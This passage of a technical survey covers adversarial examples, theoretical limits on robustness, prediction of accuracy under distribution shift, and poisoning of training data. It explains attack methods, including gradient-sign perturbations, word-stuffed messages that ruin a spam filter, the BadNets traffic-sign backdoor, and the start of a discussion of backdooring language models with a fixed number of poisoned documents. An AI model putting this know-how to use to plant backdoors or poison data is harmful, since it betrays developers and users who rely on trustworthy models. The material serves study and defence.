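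A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, three for each pixel. A linear classifier gives each number a weight and compares the weighted total with a threshold, much like the toy spam filter. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, pointed out that an attacker can raise every number that has a positive weight by a small amount ε and lower every number that has a negative weight by the same amount. All the changes then push the score the same way. With n inputs and weights of average size m, the score moves by

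ε · m · n

For 3,072 inputs, weights of size 0.05 and a change of 8/255 in each input, the score can shift by up to about 4.8. In a classifier that converts scores to probabilities with the logistic function, a shift of 4.8 can take an image from 92% "cat" to 8% "cat", although no input has changed by more than about 3% of the brightness range. If the changes had random signs, most of them would cancel out and the score would typically move by only 0.09. A model can therefore perform well under random noise and still fail under an attack of the same size.

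Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. Changing each pixel by a quarter of the brightness range raised the error rate to 99%, though people could still read the digits. The argument also helps explain transfer, in which an attack built on one model succeeds against another. Models trained for the same task tend to learn similar weights, so a change that lines up with one model's weights lines up fairly well with another's.

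Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that designers build them from nearly linear components because these are easier to train. To test this, they measured how a deep network's error changed with each pixel, then moved every pixel one step in the direction that increased the error. The network then misread 89.4% of the digits.

This is good evidence, but not proof, that deep networks are linear enough to attack in one step. Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning they follow a different linear rule in each small region of the input space. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that the path from an image to its attacked version crosses many of these regions, which contradicts the assumption that one linear rule covers the whole change. The attack may still work because neighbouring regions have similar slopes. The larger gap in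 the argument is that a deep network, unlike a linear classifier, can in principle be flat around every training example. The linear argument doesn't establish whether training finds such a network.

### Why errors lie close in many dimensions

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (2018), Gilmer, Metz and colleagues looked for an explanation that doesn't depend on the model's design. They trained a network on 50 million points in 500-dimensional space to tell whether each point lay on a sphere of radius 1 or a surrounding sphere of radius 1.3. The network made no errors on 20 million random test points, but a deliberate search from random points on the inner sphere found errors at an average distance of 0.18. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

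The geometry of spheres explains why a model that is rarely wrong can still have an error close to most points. On a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions, the height of a random point, measured from the center along any fixed direction, has a standard deviation of 1/√n, because the squares of its n coordinates must add up to 1. In 3,072 dimensions this is 0.018, so nearly the whole surface lies in a thin band around the equator, where the height is 0. If a model misclassifies 1% of the points, all of them in a cap around the top, the cap must reach down to 2.33 standard deviations above the equator, a height of 0.042. A typical point is near the equator and therefore only about 0.04 from an error. By comparison, two random points are about √2, or 1.4, apart, because they are almost at right angles to each other.

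A cap is the best case for the defender. According to a classical theorem, an isoperimetric inequality, errors of any other shape that cover the same share of the sphere are within a given distance of at least as many points. For any model with error rate μ, a typical point therefore lies no further from an error than about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n

where Φ⁻¹ turns a share of the normal distribution into a number of standard deviations. Doubling this distance would mean cutting the error rate from 1% to about one in 600,000. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs and found that the distances were all close to the theoretical maximum. On this task, then, the only way to make a network much more robust was to make it more accurate. A perfect classifier would have no adversarial examples at all, and one of the three designs did learn a perfect rule when it had unlimited data.

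*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) extended the argument to every space with concentration of measure, where nearly all points lie close to any set that contains at least half the probability. Suppose a model errs on 1% of inputs in such a space. If at least half of all inputs were far from every error, nearly all inputs would lie close to that half, including some of the errors, which is a contradiction. So more than half of all inputs are close to an error, and applying concentration again shows that nearly all are. The paper leaves open whether natural images form such a space.

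### Do natural images fit the theorems?

Images don't lie on a sphere. Each of their numbers falls between a minimum and a maximum, so they lie in a cube. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a similar theorem for cubes with sides of length 1. It concerns any class of images to which the classifier assigns at most half of the cube. Let U be the highest density of that class, relative to random static that fills the cube evenly. The share of the class that the classifier gets wrong, or would get wrong after a change of Euclidean length ε, is at least

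1 − U · e^(−2πε²) / (2πε)

For random static, U is 1, and a change of length 1 is enough to fool the classifier on 99.97% of inputs. The 3,072-dimensional cube is 55 units from corner to opposite corner, so a change of length 1 is small.

Photographs are much less varied than random static, however, and the guarantee weakens quickly as U grows. If the images of a class filled a smaller cube with sides half as long, U would be 2 to the power 3,072, and the formula would guarantee nothing until ε reached about 18, whereas a change of 8/255 in every number has a length of only 1.7. The theorem also counts an image as vulnerable if it is near the boundary between two classes, even if a small change really does move it from one class to the other.

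Shafahi and colleagues then showed that a large number of dimensions doesn't by itself make classifiers easier to fool. They took MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and replaced every pixel with a block of identical pixels. They proved that the best achievable robustness, measured by the change per pixel, stays the same however large the blocks are. In an experiment, they compared enlarged digits (3,136 dimensions) with CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles (3,072 dimensions). The photograph classifiers were far easier to fool, and the researchers attributed this at least partly to the greater variety of the images. They concluded that the question in their title is "ill-posed", since the answer depends on the data, the attacker's strength and how the size of a change is measured.

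A more direct test of whether geometry forces errors to be close to other images is to look for a set of images as large as a classifier's error set that has few other images nearby. If such a set exists, a classifier could make all its errors there and be robust elsewhere. Gilmer and colleagues found a set that contained 1% of the MNIST digits and lay at an average distance of 6.59 from the others. An ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of 1.3, about five times closer than geometry required.

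*Empirically Measuring Concentration* (Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) introduced a general method for finding sets of images that grow little when nearby images are added. On CIFAR-10, the method found a set with about 6% of the images, which grew to 18% after adding every image within 8/255 per pixel of it. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (Prescott, Zhang and Evans, 2021) searched among sets that lie on one side of a flat boundary and found one that grew only from 5.2% to 6.3%. Geometry therefore allows a classifier with an error rate of about 5% to have a robust accuracy of over 93%. The half-space method also estimated 84.18% on artificial data where the true value is 84.13%, so the result seems reliable.

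It is less clear whether any learner could reach this limit. Prescott and colleagues proved that an error set with few neighbours exists, but nothing ensures that a learner's errors will fall there. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) argues that such measurements give an unrealistic limit because they ignore the labels. Real classifiers probably err mostly on ambiguous images, which may have many more neighbours.

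Human vision is another reason to doubt that geometry is the whole explanation. The theorems cover every classifier, including a person, and people misclassify some small photographs. If geometry alone put an error next to almost every image, tiny changes would make people misread almost every image too, but most adversarial examples don't fool people.

*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks* (2025) avoids the assumption about images by considering convolutional networks with random weights. These networks have the layered structure common in image recognition, and the paper uses an isoperimetric inequality for rotations to prove that adversarial examples exist for them. This suggests that some of the vulnerability is there before training. But training changes the weights, and the proofs the paper lists for trained networks cover only those with two layers.

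### When accuracy and robustness conflict

In the sphere task, a more accurate model was also more robust. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a task in which more accurate models are less robust. Each example has a label of +1 or −1 and one strong feature, which equals the label 95% of the time. It also has d weak features, each equal to the label times a small number η, plus random noise with standard deviation 1.

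Let d be 10,000 and η be 3/√d, or 0.03. A single weak feature has the same sign as the label only 51.2% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its mean of 0.03 is three standard deviations from zero, and its sign matches the label 99.87% of the time. A learner trained for high accuracy will use this average and mostly ignore the strong feature.

Now an attacker shifts every weak feature by 0.06 towards the wrong label. The shift is small compared with the noise in each feature, but it moves the mean of the average from 0.03 to −0.03. The classifier is then right only 0.13% of the time. The strong feature is either +1 or −1, so a shift of 0.06 can't reverse it. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time, with or without the attack.

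Tsipras and colleagues proved that no classifier can do well on both counts. If its ordinary accuracy is at least 1 − δ, its robust accuracy is at most 19δ:

| Ordinary accuracy | Highest possible robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| 99% | 19% |
| 96% | 76% |
| 95% | 95% |

The factor of 19 comes from inputs on which the strong and weak features disagree. In unaltered data, they disagree almost only when the strong feature is wrong, which happens for 5% of examples. An attacker can create the same disagreement by reversing the weak features of the other 95%, whose strong feature is right. The classifier can't tell the two kinds of input apart, so it must treat them the same way. Each percentage point of ordinary accuracy that it loses by relying on the strong feature therefore gains it 95/5, or 19, points of robust accuracy.

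More data would not help, because the limit applies even to someone who knows the exact distribution. The attack in this example arguably destroys real evidence, since an ideal observer who saw only the altered input and didn't know about the attacker would also choose the wrong label. The example therefore resembles image recognition only if photographs contain similar weak features that help a model but are ignored by people. Tsipras and colleagues suggest that such features may be why models beat people on some benchmarks.

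They found a similar pattern in linear classifiers trained on MNIST. Adding pixels only weakly related to the label made the classifiers more accurate but less robust. *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) generalises this finding. For losses that are linear in the features, the trade-off comes entirely from the non-robust features, and for other losses these features set an upper limit on it. The trade-off would disappear if robust features could replace them without loss of accuracy.

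### More data

Robustness may also be possible but require more examples. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied two classes that form bell-shaped clouds in d dimensions, centred on opposite points. They set the noise so that a single labelled example is enough to learn a classifier with 99% accuracy. They proved that if an attacker may change each coordinate by up to ε, any learning method needs at least on the order of ε²√d / log d examples, and that simple averaging succeeds with on the order of ε²√d.

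In one illustration, each input has 3,072 coordinates, and each coordinate has a mean of +1 or −1 and noise with a standard deviation of 4.8. A learner that uses a single example as its list of weights copies that example's noise along with the signal. When the classifier scores a random input, the noise in the weights largely cancels out over thousands of coordinates, so accuracy is about 99%. But an attacker can exploit every noisy weight, and a shift of 0.25 per coordinate cuts accuracy to about 50%. Averaging five examples reduces the noise in the weights and brings accuracy under the same attack back to about 99%. Going from one example to five is a modest increase, but for a fixed ε the number of examples needed grows with the square root of the number of dimensions.

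The number of training examples needed for robustness also depends on the kind of data. Schmidt and colleagues analysed a second task in which every coordinate is either +1 or −1. A linear classifier again needs many more examples to be robust, but rounding each coordinate to the nearer value before classifying undoes the attack, and one example is enough. MNIST digits are nearly black and white, which may be why researchers made progress on them first. Schmidt and colleagues also trained a network on attacked CIFAR-10 images. Under attack, it classified practically all of its training images correctly, but only 47% of new ones. Its accuracy on unaltered new images was about 87%, so it was mainly the robustness that failed to generalise. This fits the theory, but doesn't show how many more photographs would close the gap.

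### More parameters

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that robustness can also require a larger model. They measured robustness by the Lipschitz constant L, the most that a model's output can change per unit of change in its input. For a model with p parameters that fits n noisy examples in d dimensions more closely than the noise should allow, L must be at least on the order of

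√(nd / p)

About n parameters are enough to fit the data, but keeping L small takes about nd, or d times as many.

The proof works by counting models. A smooth function is almost constant on concentrated data, such as points on a sphere, so it is very unlikely to match random labels by being high on half the examples and low on the other half. The probability that one given model fits all n labels is about e^(−nd/L²). A family with p parameters contains roughly e^p noticeably different models, if we ignore logarithmic factors. For any of them to fit, p must be at least about nd/L².

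Bubeck and Sellke compared this with published experiments on the 60,000 training images of MNIST. They assumed an effective dimension between 15 and 150, because digits vary in far fewer ways than their 784 pixels allow. Under that assumption, a network would require 1 to 10 million parameters. In the experiments, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at around 3 million. They called the comparison "highly speculative", and it is only weak support because the assumed range for the dimension is so wide. For ImageNet, which has 14 million larger photographs, they estimated 10 to 100 billion parameters, at a time when robustly trained networks had at most about a billion.

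Their theorem gives a necessary condition, so a model that is large enough may still be fragile. It also doesn't apply to a model whose training stops before it starts to fit the noise. Much of the theorem's strength comes from assuming that the data are concentrated. Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, dropped this assumption and obtained a bound of order √(n/p), without the factor d. That bound is uninformative once a model has more parameters than examples. They also proved a bound of order n^(1/d), which doesn't depend on the size of the model, but for 50,000 examples in 3,072 dimensions n^(1/d) is only 1.004.

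Two results from 2026 narrow the gap between these positions. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) covers data in which extreme values are more common than Bubeck and Sellke allowed. The original bound still holds as long as the number of parameters, times a logarithmic factor, is no more than about 61 times the number of examples. For larger models the guarantee is weaker, and Peter constructed data for which this loss is real. The proven minimum number of parameters needed to keep L small then falls from about nd to about n√d. When d is 3,072, this is a drop from 3,072 parameters per example to about 55. Peter also reports that in July 2026 Shmalo proved an earlier conjecture about two-layer networks, up to a logarithmic factor, without the limit on the size of the weights that Bubeck and Sellke had needed.

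### Proving that an error exists and finding it

For a linear classifier with known weights, it is possible to prove whether an attacker can change the label of any given input. In the example with 3,072 weights of size 0.05, an attacker with a budget of 8/255 can flip the label of every image whose score is less than 4.8 from the threshold, and no others (ignoring pixels that are already fully black or white). As with the toy spam filter, this allows instance prediction once the correct label is known.

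Tsipras, Schmidt and their colleagues proved that some changes to inputs are harmful without referring to any particular model. In the task Tsipras and colleagues studied, shifting each weak feature by 0.06 towards the wrong label defeats every highly accurate classifier. Schmidt and colleagues needed only one fixed change per class to prove their lower bound. But both groups had invented their data and so knew its exact distribution, which nobody knows for photographs.

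The sphere theorem applies to errors of every shape, so it can't show in which direction the nearest error to a given point lies. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) partly closes this gap by proving that an algorithm can find a nearby error in polynomial time when the input consists of many independent parts. This guarantee doesn't cover photographs, because their pixels are not independent.

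Finding the nearest input that a neural network misclassifies is NP-hard in general. Attackers usually follow the gradient of the model's loss and stop at the first mistake they reach, which may not be the nearest. This search can prove that an input is vulnerable but not that it is safe. In Gilmer's experiments with fewer than 100 dimensions, it found no errors, though some may have existed. Certified defences avoid the search by proving, for one input at a time, that no change within the allowed limit alters the label.

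## Experiments on natural distribution shift

Hoeffding's bound predicts a model's error rate only when new inputs come from the same distribution as the test set. When a model moves to a new hospital or a new camera, the usual theoretical guarantee is that its accuracy will change by no more than the distance between the old and new distributions, which is often too large to be very useful. Experiments since 2019 have shown that accuracy after such a move is often far more predictable than this guarantee suggests. These experiments provide a baseline for how well failures can be predicted in the absence of deliberate deception.

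### Two test sets, rebuilt

By 2019, researchers had been comparing image classifiers on the same CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test photographs for almost ten years. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) repeated the original procedure to make a second test set for each, drawing new images from the same sources and following the same labelling instructions. The new test sets had 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet.

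Every model did worse on the new images, but the ranking of the models hardly changed. The best CIFAR-10 model fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, and weaker ones lost up to 15 percentage points. On ImageNet, models lost 11 to 14 points, equivalent to about five years of progress in the field.

Chance can't explain losses of this size, since the margin of error with 10,000 images is about one point. Each extra point on the old CIFAR-10 test came with about 1.7 extra points on the new one. If models had overfitted to the old test sets, which researchers had reused for years, the newest models, which had been tuned the most, should have gained little on the new images. This is evidence against Seldin's view that popular data sets are heavily overfitted, at least for these two, although Recht and colleagues could not rule out a loss from overfitting that was the same for every model.

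They concluded that the new images were probably slightly harder. For ImageNet, they had recorded what share of paid annotators agreed that each image showed the named object. The models' accuracy fell by 12 points on a test set with an average agreement of 73%, but rose by 2 points on one with 93% agreement drawn from the same pool. All the images had correct labels. But agreement on the original test images was 71%, so differences in agreement can't fully explain the 12-point drop, and it remained unclear what made the new images harder.

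### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues evaluated more than 3,000 models and found the same regularity in many other settings, including satellite photographs taken in later years. A model's accuracy on the new data was often close to a linear function of its accuracy on the old data when both were plotted on a probit scale, whatever the model's design, size or training time.

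The probit scale replaces an accuracy with Φ⁻¹(accuracy), a number of standard deviations. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. Without such a scale, a straight line soon gives absurd results. The unscaled line that Recht and colleagues fitted for CIFAR-10 would give 0% to a model that scored 43% on the old test, though guessing among ten classes gets 10%. The scaled version is

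Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = a · Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) + b

For the rebuilt CIFAR-10 test, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, give a slope a of 0.842 and an intercept b of −0.216. One of the networks that Recht and colleagues tested scored 95.9% on the old images. Its forecast takes three steps:

1. Φ⁻¹(0.959) = 1.739
2. 0.842 × 1.739 − 0.216 = 1.248
3. Φ(1.248) = 0.894, or 89.4%

The model's measured accuracy on the new images was 89.7%. The same line gives 94.4% for the best model, which scored 95.5%, and 78.7% for an early network, which scored 77.5%. These comparisons check how well the line fits. They are not forecasts, because fitting the line required labels for the new images. A line of this kind accounted for 99.5% of the variation in scaled accuracy across 1,060 models on the rebuilt test, and 98.4% across 162 models on the satellite photographs.

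Recht and colleagues had suggested how such a line could arise. Suppose every image has a difficulty and every model a skill s, and a model classifies an image correctly with probability Φ(s − difficulty). If the difficulties follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the model's accuracy is

Φ( (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1) )

A new test set changes μ and σ in the same way for every model, so the models' scaled accuracies on the two sets must lie on a straight line. The key assumption is that an image that is hard for one model is hard for the others. The line predicts only a model's overall accuracy, because predicting its result on a particular image would also require knowing how difficult that image is.

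### Agreement in place of labels

The line is of limited practical use because anyone with enough labels to fit it could measure the model's accuracy directly. Baek and colleagues found a substitute that needs no labels. They recorded how often pairs of neural networks gave the same answer on familiar data and on new data. On a probit scale, these agreement rates also fell on a line, with nearly the same slope and intercept as the line for accuracy. For the rebuilt CIFAR-10 test, the slope was 0.857 and the intercept was −0.205. Using these values in the forecast above gives 90.1%, within half a point of the measured accuracy.

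Estimates from a refined version of the method were off by an average of 1.1 points on the rebuilt CIFAR-10 test and 2.1 points on the ImageNet one. They were off by about 5 points on tissue slides from a new hospital and on wildlife photographs from new cameras. In those two cases accuracy didn't follow a clear line, and a user could have seen this without any labels because the agreement rates were scattered too.

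Nobody has fully explained why the two lines match for neural networks, and they don't match for other kinds of model, such as random forests. Two networks can agree because both are right or because both make the same mistake, and no theorem guarantees that the proportion of each stays the same on new data.

In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this method and nine others that predict performance without labels, using 1,444 trained models and 29 shifted data sets. Several of the others rely on how confident a model is in its answers. Yu and colleagues scored each method's ranking of the models from −1 (the reverse order) to 1 (the correct order), with 0 meaning no relation, and called a method effective if it scored above 0.7.

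| What changed | Data set | Effective methods, out of 10 | Score of the agreement method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial noise, blur and fog | CIFAR-10-C | 9 | 0.99 |
| Backgrounds | NICO++ | 9 | 0.93 |
| Test set rebuilt | CIFAR-10.1 | 4 | 0.85 |
| Camera locations | iWildCam | 0 | 0.51 |
| Hospital | Camelyon17 | 2 | −0.64 |
| Only blond men | CelebA | 0 | 0.16 |
| Only women who are ill | CheXpert | 1 | −0.53 |

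Earlier papers had mostly tested such methods on artificial corruptions, where nearly all of them work, so their published success rates were probably too optimistic. On the hardest data sets, the models had learned a spurious correlation, a pattern that holds in the training data but has nothing to do with the correct answer. In CelebA, a collection of portraits, most of the blond people are women, so models trained to recognise blond hair tend to be confidently wrong about blond men. A method that relies on confidence will overestimate the models' accuracy, and one that relies on agreement will too if the models all learned the same pattern. To check whether the narrow choice of test images caused the problem, Yu and colleagues also made predictions for single categories of a data set without a strong spurious correlation. Most of the methods they tried there worked reasonably well.

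### Predicting performance on new classes

A network's accuracy on familiar data may be a poor predictor of its performance on a new task. In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) trained networks on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, then froze each network and trained a linear classifier on its internal features to recognise other classes. Networks with almost the same accuracy on CIFAR-10 differed widely on the new classes.

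The geometry of the features was a better predictor. Inside a network, the images of one class form a cloud of points. If training has squeezed these clouds into very few dimensions, the network has probably kept only the information it needed to separate the original ten classes. Chou and colleagues found that networks whose clouds had fewer dimensions did worse on new classes. But on corrupted images of the original classes, ordinary test accuracy was the best predictor, though it was not always reliable.

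They also applied their markers to publicly available ImageNet networks, each of which came in an older version and a newer, more accurate one. Choosing by the markers gave the version that did better on a new task in 92 of 126 comparisons, or 73%. Choosing the more accurate version was right only 37% of the time, apparently over a larger set of 180 comparisons. But the markers nearly always pointed to the older version, and according to the published results, always choosing the older version would have been right in 85 of the 126 comparisons. The test is therefore good evidence that gaining accuracy can make a network's features less transferable, but only weak evidence that the markers can identify the affected networks.

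### Where the line breaks

The line fits the tissue slides badly. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% accuracy at familiar hospitals scored between about 50% (no better than guessing) and 95% at a new one. Hospitals stain and photograph tissue differently, and the data from familiar hospitals probably don't determine which of these differences a model will depend on.

How well a line fits also depends on the type of change. When Miller and colleagues added ordinary random noise to CIFAR-10 images, a line accounted for only 44% of the variation in accuracy, compared with 93% when the noise had the same pattern of correlations between pixels as the photographs. This matches their theory, which predicts a line when the shift rescales the variation in the data without changing its shape.

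A line may also fit poorly because the models are too similar. *Vision Transformer Neural Architecture Search for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ho, Vo and colleagues, 2025) evaluated 3,000 image classifiers of one general design on eight shifted data sets and found that accuracy on familiar data did not predict accuracy on shifted data very well. But accuracy on familiar data varied by only about 1.4 points on average among these models, compared with 15 points among the CIFAR-10 models of Recht and colleagues. Over such a narrow range, small differences between designs can hide a trend that would be obvious over a wider one. The line is therefore more useful for separating good models from bad ones than for choosing between two good ones, which is the choice a buyer usually faces.

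The line sometimes slopes downwards, meaning models with higher accuracy on familiar data do worse on new data. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) reports this for real data. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, showed that noisy training data combined with irrelevant features can be enough to cause it. For example, a model trained on some wrong labels can fit them only by giving weight to irrelevant details that happen to set the mislabelled examples apart. If those details vary little in familiar data, this does little harm there, but it can do a lot of harm once a shift makes them vary more. Spurious correlations can have a similar effect, since a model that uses the background as a clue scores higher until the backgrounds change.

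A good fit can also be misleading. In *Data Curation Matters*, Mattioli, Ait-Hadichou and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict from census-style records whether people in various US states earned more than $50,000. When language models first converted the records into lists of numbers, many of the classifiers gave the same answer for everyone. Such a classifier's accuracy in each state is the share of people there for whom that answer is correct. Many useless models therefore fall on the same point of the graph, which can make the line appear to fit much better than it does.

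### When several models make the same mistake

A common safeguard is to ask several models and accept the majority's answer. Suppose five models each get 20% of yes-or-no questions wrong. If their errors are independent, at least three will be wrong on 5.8% of questions. If they all fail on the same questions, the majority will be wrong on 20%, the same as a single model.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried to predict which language models fail together. They collected responses from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and compared them using file compression. A compressor can store two responses together in less space if they share a lot of structure than if they are unrelated. They subtracted the part of this saving that came from the responses' length and characters, which they estimated by shuffling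 the characters. They then tested the models on ten unrelated benchmarks and counted how often each pair chose the same wrong answer, beyond what chance would produce.

Pairs of models with less similar responses shared fewer wrong answers. After controlling for the models' accuracy and how similar their responses were in meaning, the rank correlation between dissimilarity and shared wrong answers was −0.216 (95% interval −0.309 to −0.122), and it was negative on all ten benchmarks. The effect is modest, accounting for about 5% of the variation in rank, and the correlation shrank to −0.106 under one of two better measures of meaning. Versions of the score that removed each model's general style gave stronger correlations, from about −0.25 to −0.34.

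Tieman and Markou also used the score to choose groups of five models. Under majority vote, the most diverse groups gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for equally capable groups, and gave slightly more correct answers. A buyer could avoid about a tenth of the wrong answers by choosing models this way, without labelled data from the task. But most of the wrong majorities remained, and the score can't predict which questions will produce them. Buying models from different companies doesn't ensure that their errors are independent, because such models choose the same wrong answers more often than their error rates would suggest. To defeat the vote, an attacker needs only one input on which most of the models fail, and an attack built on one model often works on others.

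### Shifts chosen after seeing the model

Miller and colleagues proved that a line must appear in a simple case, and the proof shows what an attacker can change. In this case, a linear classifier separates two classes that form bell-shaped clouds in d dimensions. A shift then moves the clouds' centres in opposite directions. If its direction is random and d is large, the shift hardly affects the score, just as random changes to many pixels mostly cancel out.

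For a classifier with d = 3,072 and 95% accuracy, a random shift of two standard deviations of the noise typically changes the scaled accuracy by 2/√3,072, or 0.036, which leaves the accuracy between 94.6% and 95.4%. An attacker who knows the weights can point a shift of the same size directly against them, which lowers the scaled accuracy from 1.645 to −0.355 and the accuracy to 36%. This shift might barely affect another classifier that is also 95% accurate but has very different weights. Accuracy on familiar data would then be almost useless for predicting accuracy after the attack.

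Selecting images without altering them can bend the line that relates models' accuracy on ordinary photographs to their accuracy on a new data set. ImageNet-A consists of real photographs chosen because one particular network, a ResNet-50, had misclassified them. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, found that models less accurate than this network on ordinary ImageNet photographs scored close to chance on ImageNet-A, while accuracy rose steeply among better models, so the graph bends sharply at the ResNet-50. Only one of the ten methods that Yu and colleagues tested was effective on this data set, and the agreement method scored just 0.20.

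Several studies have compared natural and adversarial robustness in the same models. Recht and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 model that had undergone adversarial training, which means training on attacked inputs. It fell almost exactly on the line for ordinary models, so its resistance to attack brought no extra accuracy on the rebuilt test set. Taori and colleagues compared 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions. They measured effective robustness, which is how far a model's accuracy on shifted data exceeds what the line predicts from its accuracy on the standard test set. Robustness to artificial changes, including attacks, was at best a weak predictor of effective robustness to natural changes.

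Sets of neighbouring video frames, scored by the worst frame in each set, were a partial exception. On these, adversarially trained models were on average 6.7 points above the line in one collection and 4.9 in another. This makes sense because neighbouring frames differ only slightly, much like an image before and after an attack. But adversarial training also lowered the models' ordinary accuracy. Among networks of the same design, those with adversarial training did worse on the video frames than those without it, by an average of 8.5 points in the first collection and 0.7 in the second.

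*Robust NAS under adversarial training* (2024) seems to suggest the opposite. Across 6,466 small network designs, accuracy under attack had a fairly high rank correlation with accuracy on every type of corrupted image except those with altered contrast. But corruptions are artificial changes to pixels, so they resemble attacks more than a change of hospital or camera does. The comparison also did not control for ordinary accuracy, so the correlation may only reflect that better designs do better at everything.

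Adversarial training can make natural shift more harmful. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, tested twenty adversarially trained models and found that they relied more on backgrounds than ordinary models did. Suppose a model recognises cows by their shape alone. An attacker with a limit on the total change to the image can use all of it on the shape. If the model also looks for grass, the attacker has to divide the change between the two, so the model is harder to fool. If the limit applies to each pixel separately, the attacker can change the grass without having to change the shape any less. The background then helps only if it is a stronger signal than the shape, too strong for the permitted change to erase. In both cases, relying on grass makes the model more likely to misclassify a cow on a beach. Moayeri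 and colleagues also found that stronger spurious correlations in the training data gave higher accuracy under attack, as long as those correlations also held in the test images.

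## Experiments on poisoned training data

Poisoned data change the model itself, unlike a new hospital or camera, which changes only the inputs. The theorems on poisoning put an upper limit on the damage an attacker can do by controlling a given percentage of the training data. Experiments since 2025 suggest that for backdoors in language models, the number of poisoned documents can be a better guide to whether an attack will succeed than the percentage. But the number needed depends heavily on what the attacker wants the model to do.

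### Three early experiments

In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues measured how many poisoned messages it took to make SpamBayes, a word-scoring spam filter, unusable. They assumed that the attacker could send mail that the filter would learn from, and that the user would correctly mark all of it as spam. Each attack message contained tens of thousands of everyday words. Adding 101 of these messages to a training set of 10,000 made the filter misclassify so much legitimate mail that most users would have had no reason to keep using it. The attack broke only the assumption that nobody writes messages to influence the filter.

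As in the toy filter, a small proportion of attack messages was enough because most words are rare. After the attack, a word found in only 10 of 5,000 wanted messages would occur in at least 101 of 5,101 spam messages, about ten times the rate. The attack messages were only 1% of all messages, but they were so long that they contained roughly three-quarters of all the words in the training set.

Nelson and colleagues also simulated an attacker who wanted to block one particular message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. The attacker sent 300 messages to an inbox of 5,000 and could guess only 30% of the words in the target message. The attack changed the filter's classification of 60% of the 20 target messages tested.

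Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, attacked support vector machines, which separate two classes with the widest possible gap. A few examples near the boundary largely determine where it lies, so one well-placed example can move it a long way. The researchers trained classifiers on 100 images of two handwritten digits, such as 7s and 1s, then added a single image designed to do as much damage as possible. In the runs they showed, the error rate rose from 2–5% to 15–20%, far more than when they mislabelled an ordinary image. The added image violated an assumption that they said most learning algorithms make, that training data come from "a natural or well-behaved distribution". The attacker knew the whole training set, and the results varied a lot from run to run because the set was so small.

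In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) considered a customer who pays someone else to train a model. They trained a network to recognise US traffic signs and planted a backdoor triggered by a small yellow square. The network's average accuracy on ordinary signs was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for an honestly trained one, but it classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. When they stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign and photographed it, the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

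The customer's test relies on the assumption that test inputs resemble the inputs in use, which was false here. None of the test images would contain the trigger, so the measured accuracy would be a good estimate for ordinary signs but not for signs with a yellow square. Unlike the attacks on the spam filter and the digit classifiers, this one would not affect the error rate that a careful customer would measure.

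### Why large data sets should dilute poison

All three experiments used training sets that are small by today's standards. In the first stage of its training, called pretraining, a language model learns to predict each next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous collection of text, mostly from the web. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) point out in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* that earlier experiments on pretraining assumed the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the text, such as 0.1%.

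Large models look safe on the assumption that an attacker must poison a fixed percentage of the training data, because developers train larger models on more text. A common rule of thumb is 20 training tokens per parameter. A model with 600 million parameters then needs 12 billion tokens, and poisoning 0.1% of them takes about 7,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each. A model with 13 billion parameters needs 260 billion tokens, and poisoning the same percentage takes about 155,000 such documents.

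Theory seemed to support measuring poison as a share of the training data. The influence of one false value on an average of n values falls as 1/n. In Kearns and Li's proof, the attacker needs as many false labels for an invoice as there are honest ones, so if the amount of honest mail doubles, the attacker needs twice as much poison.

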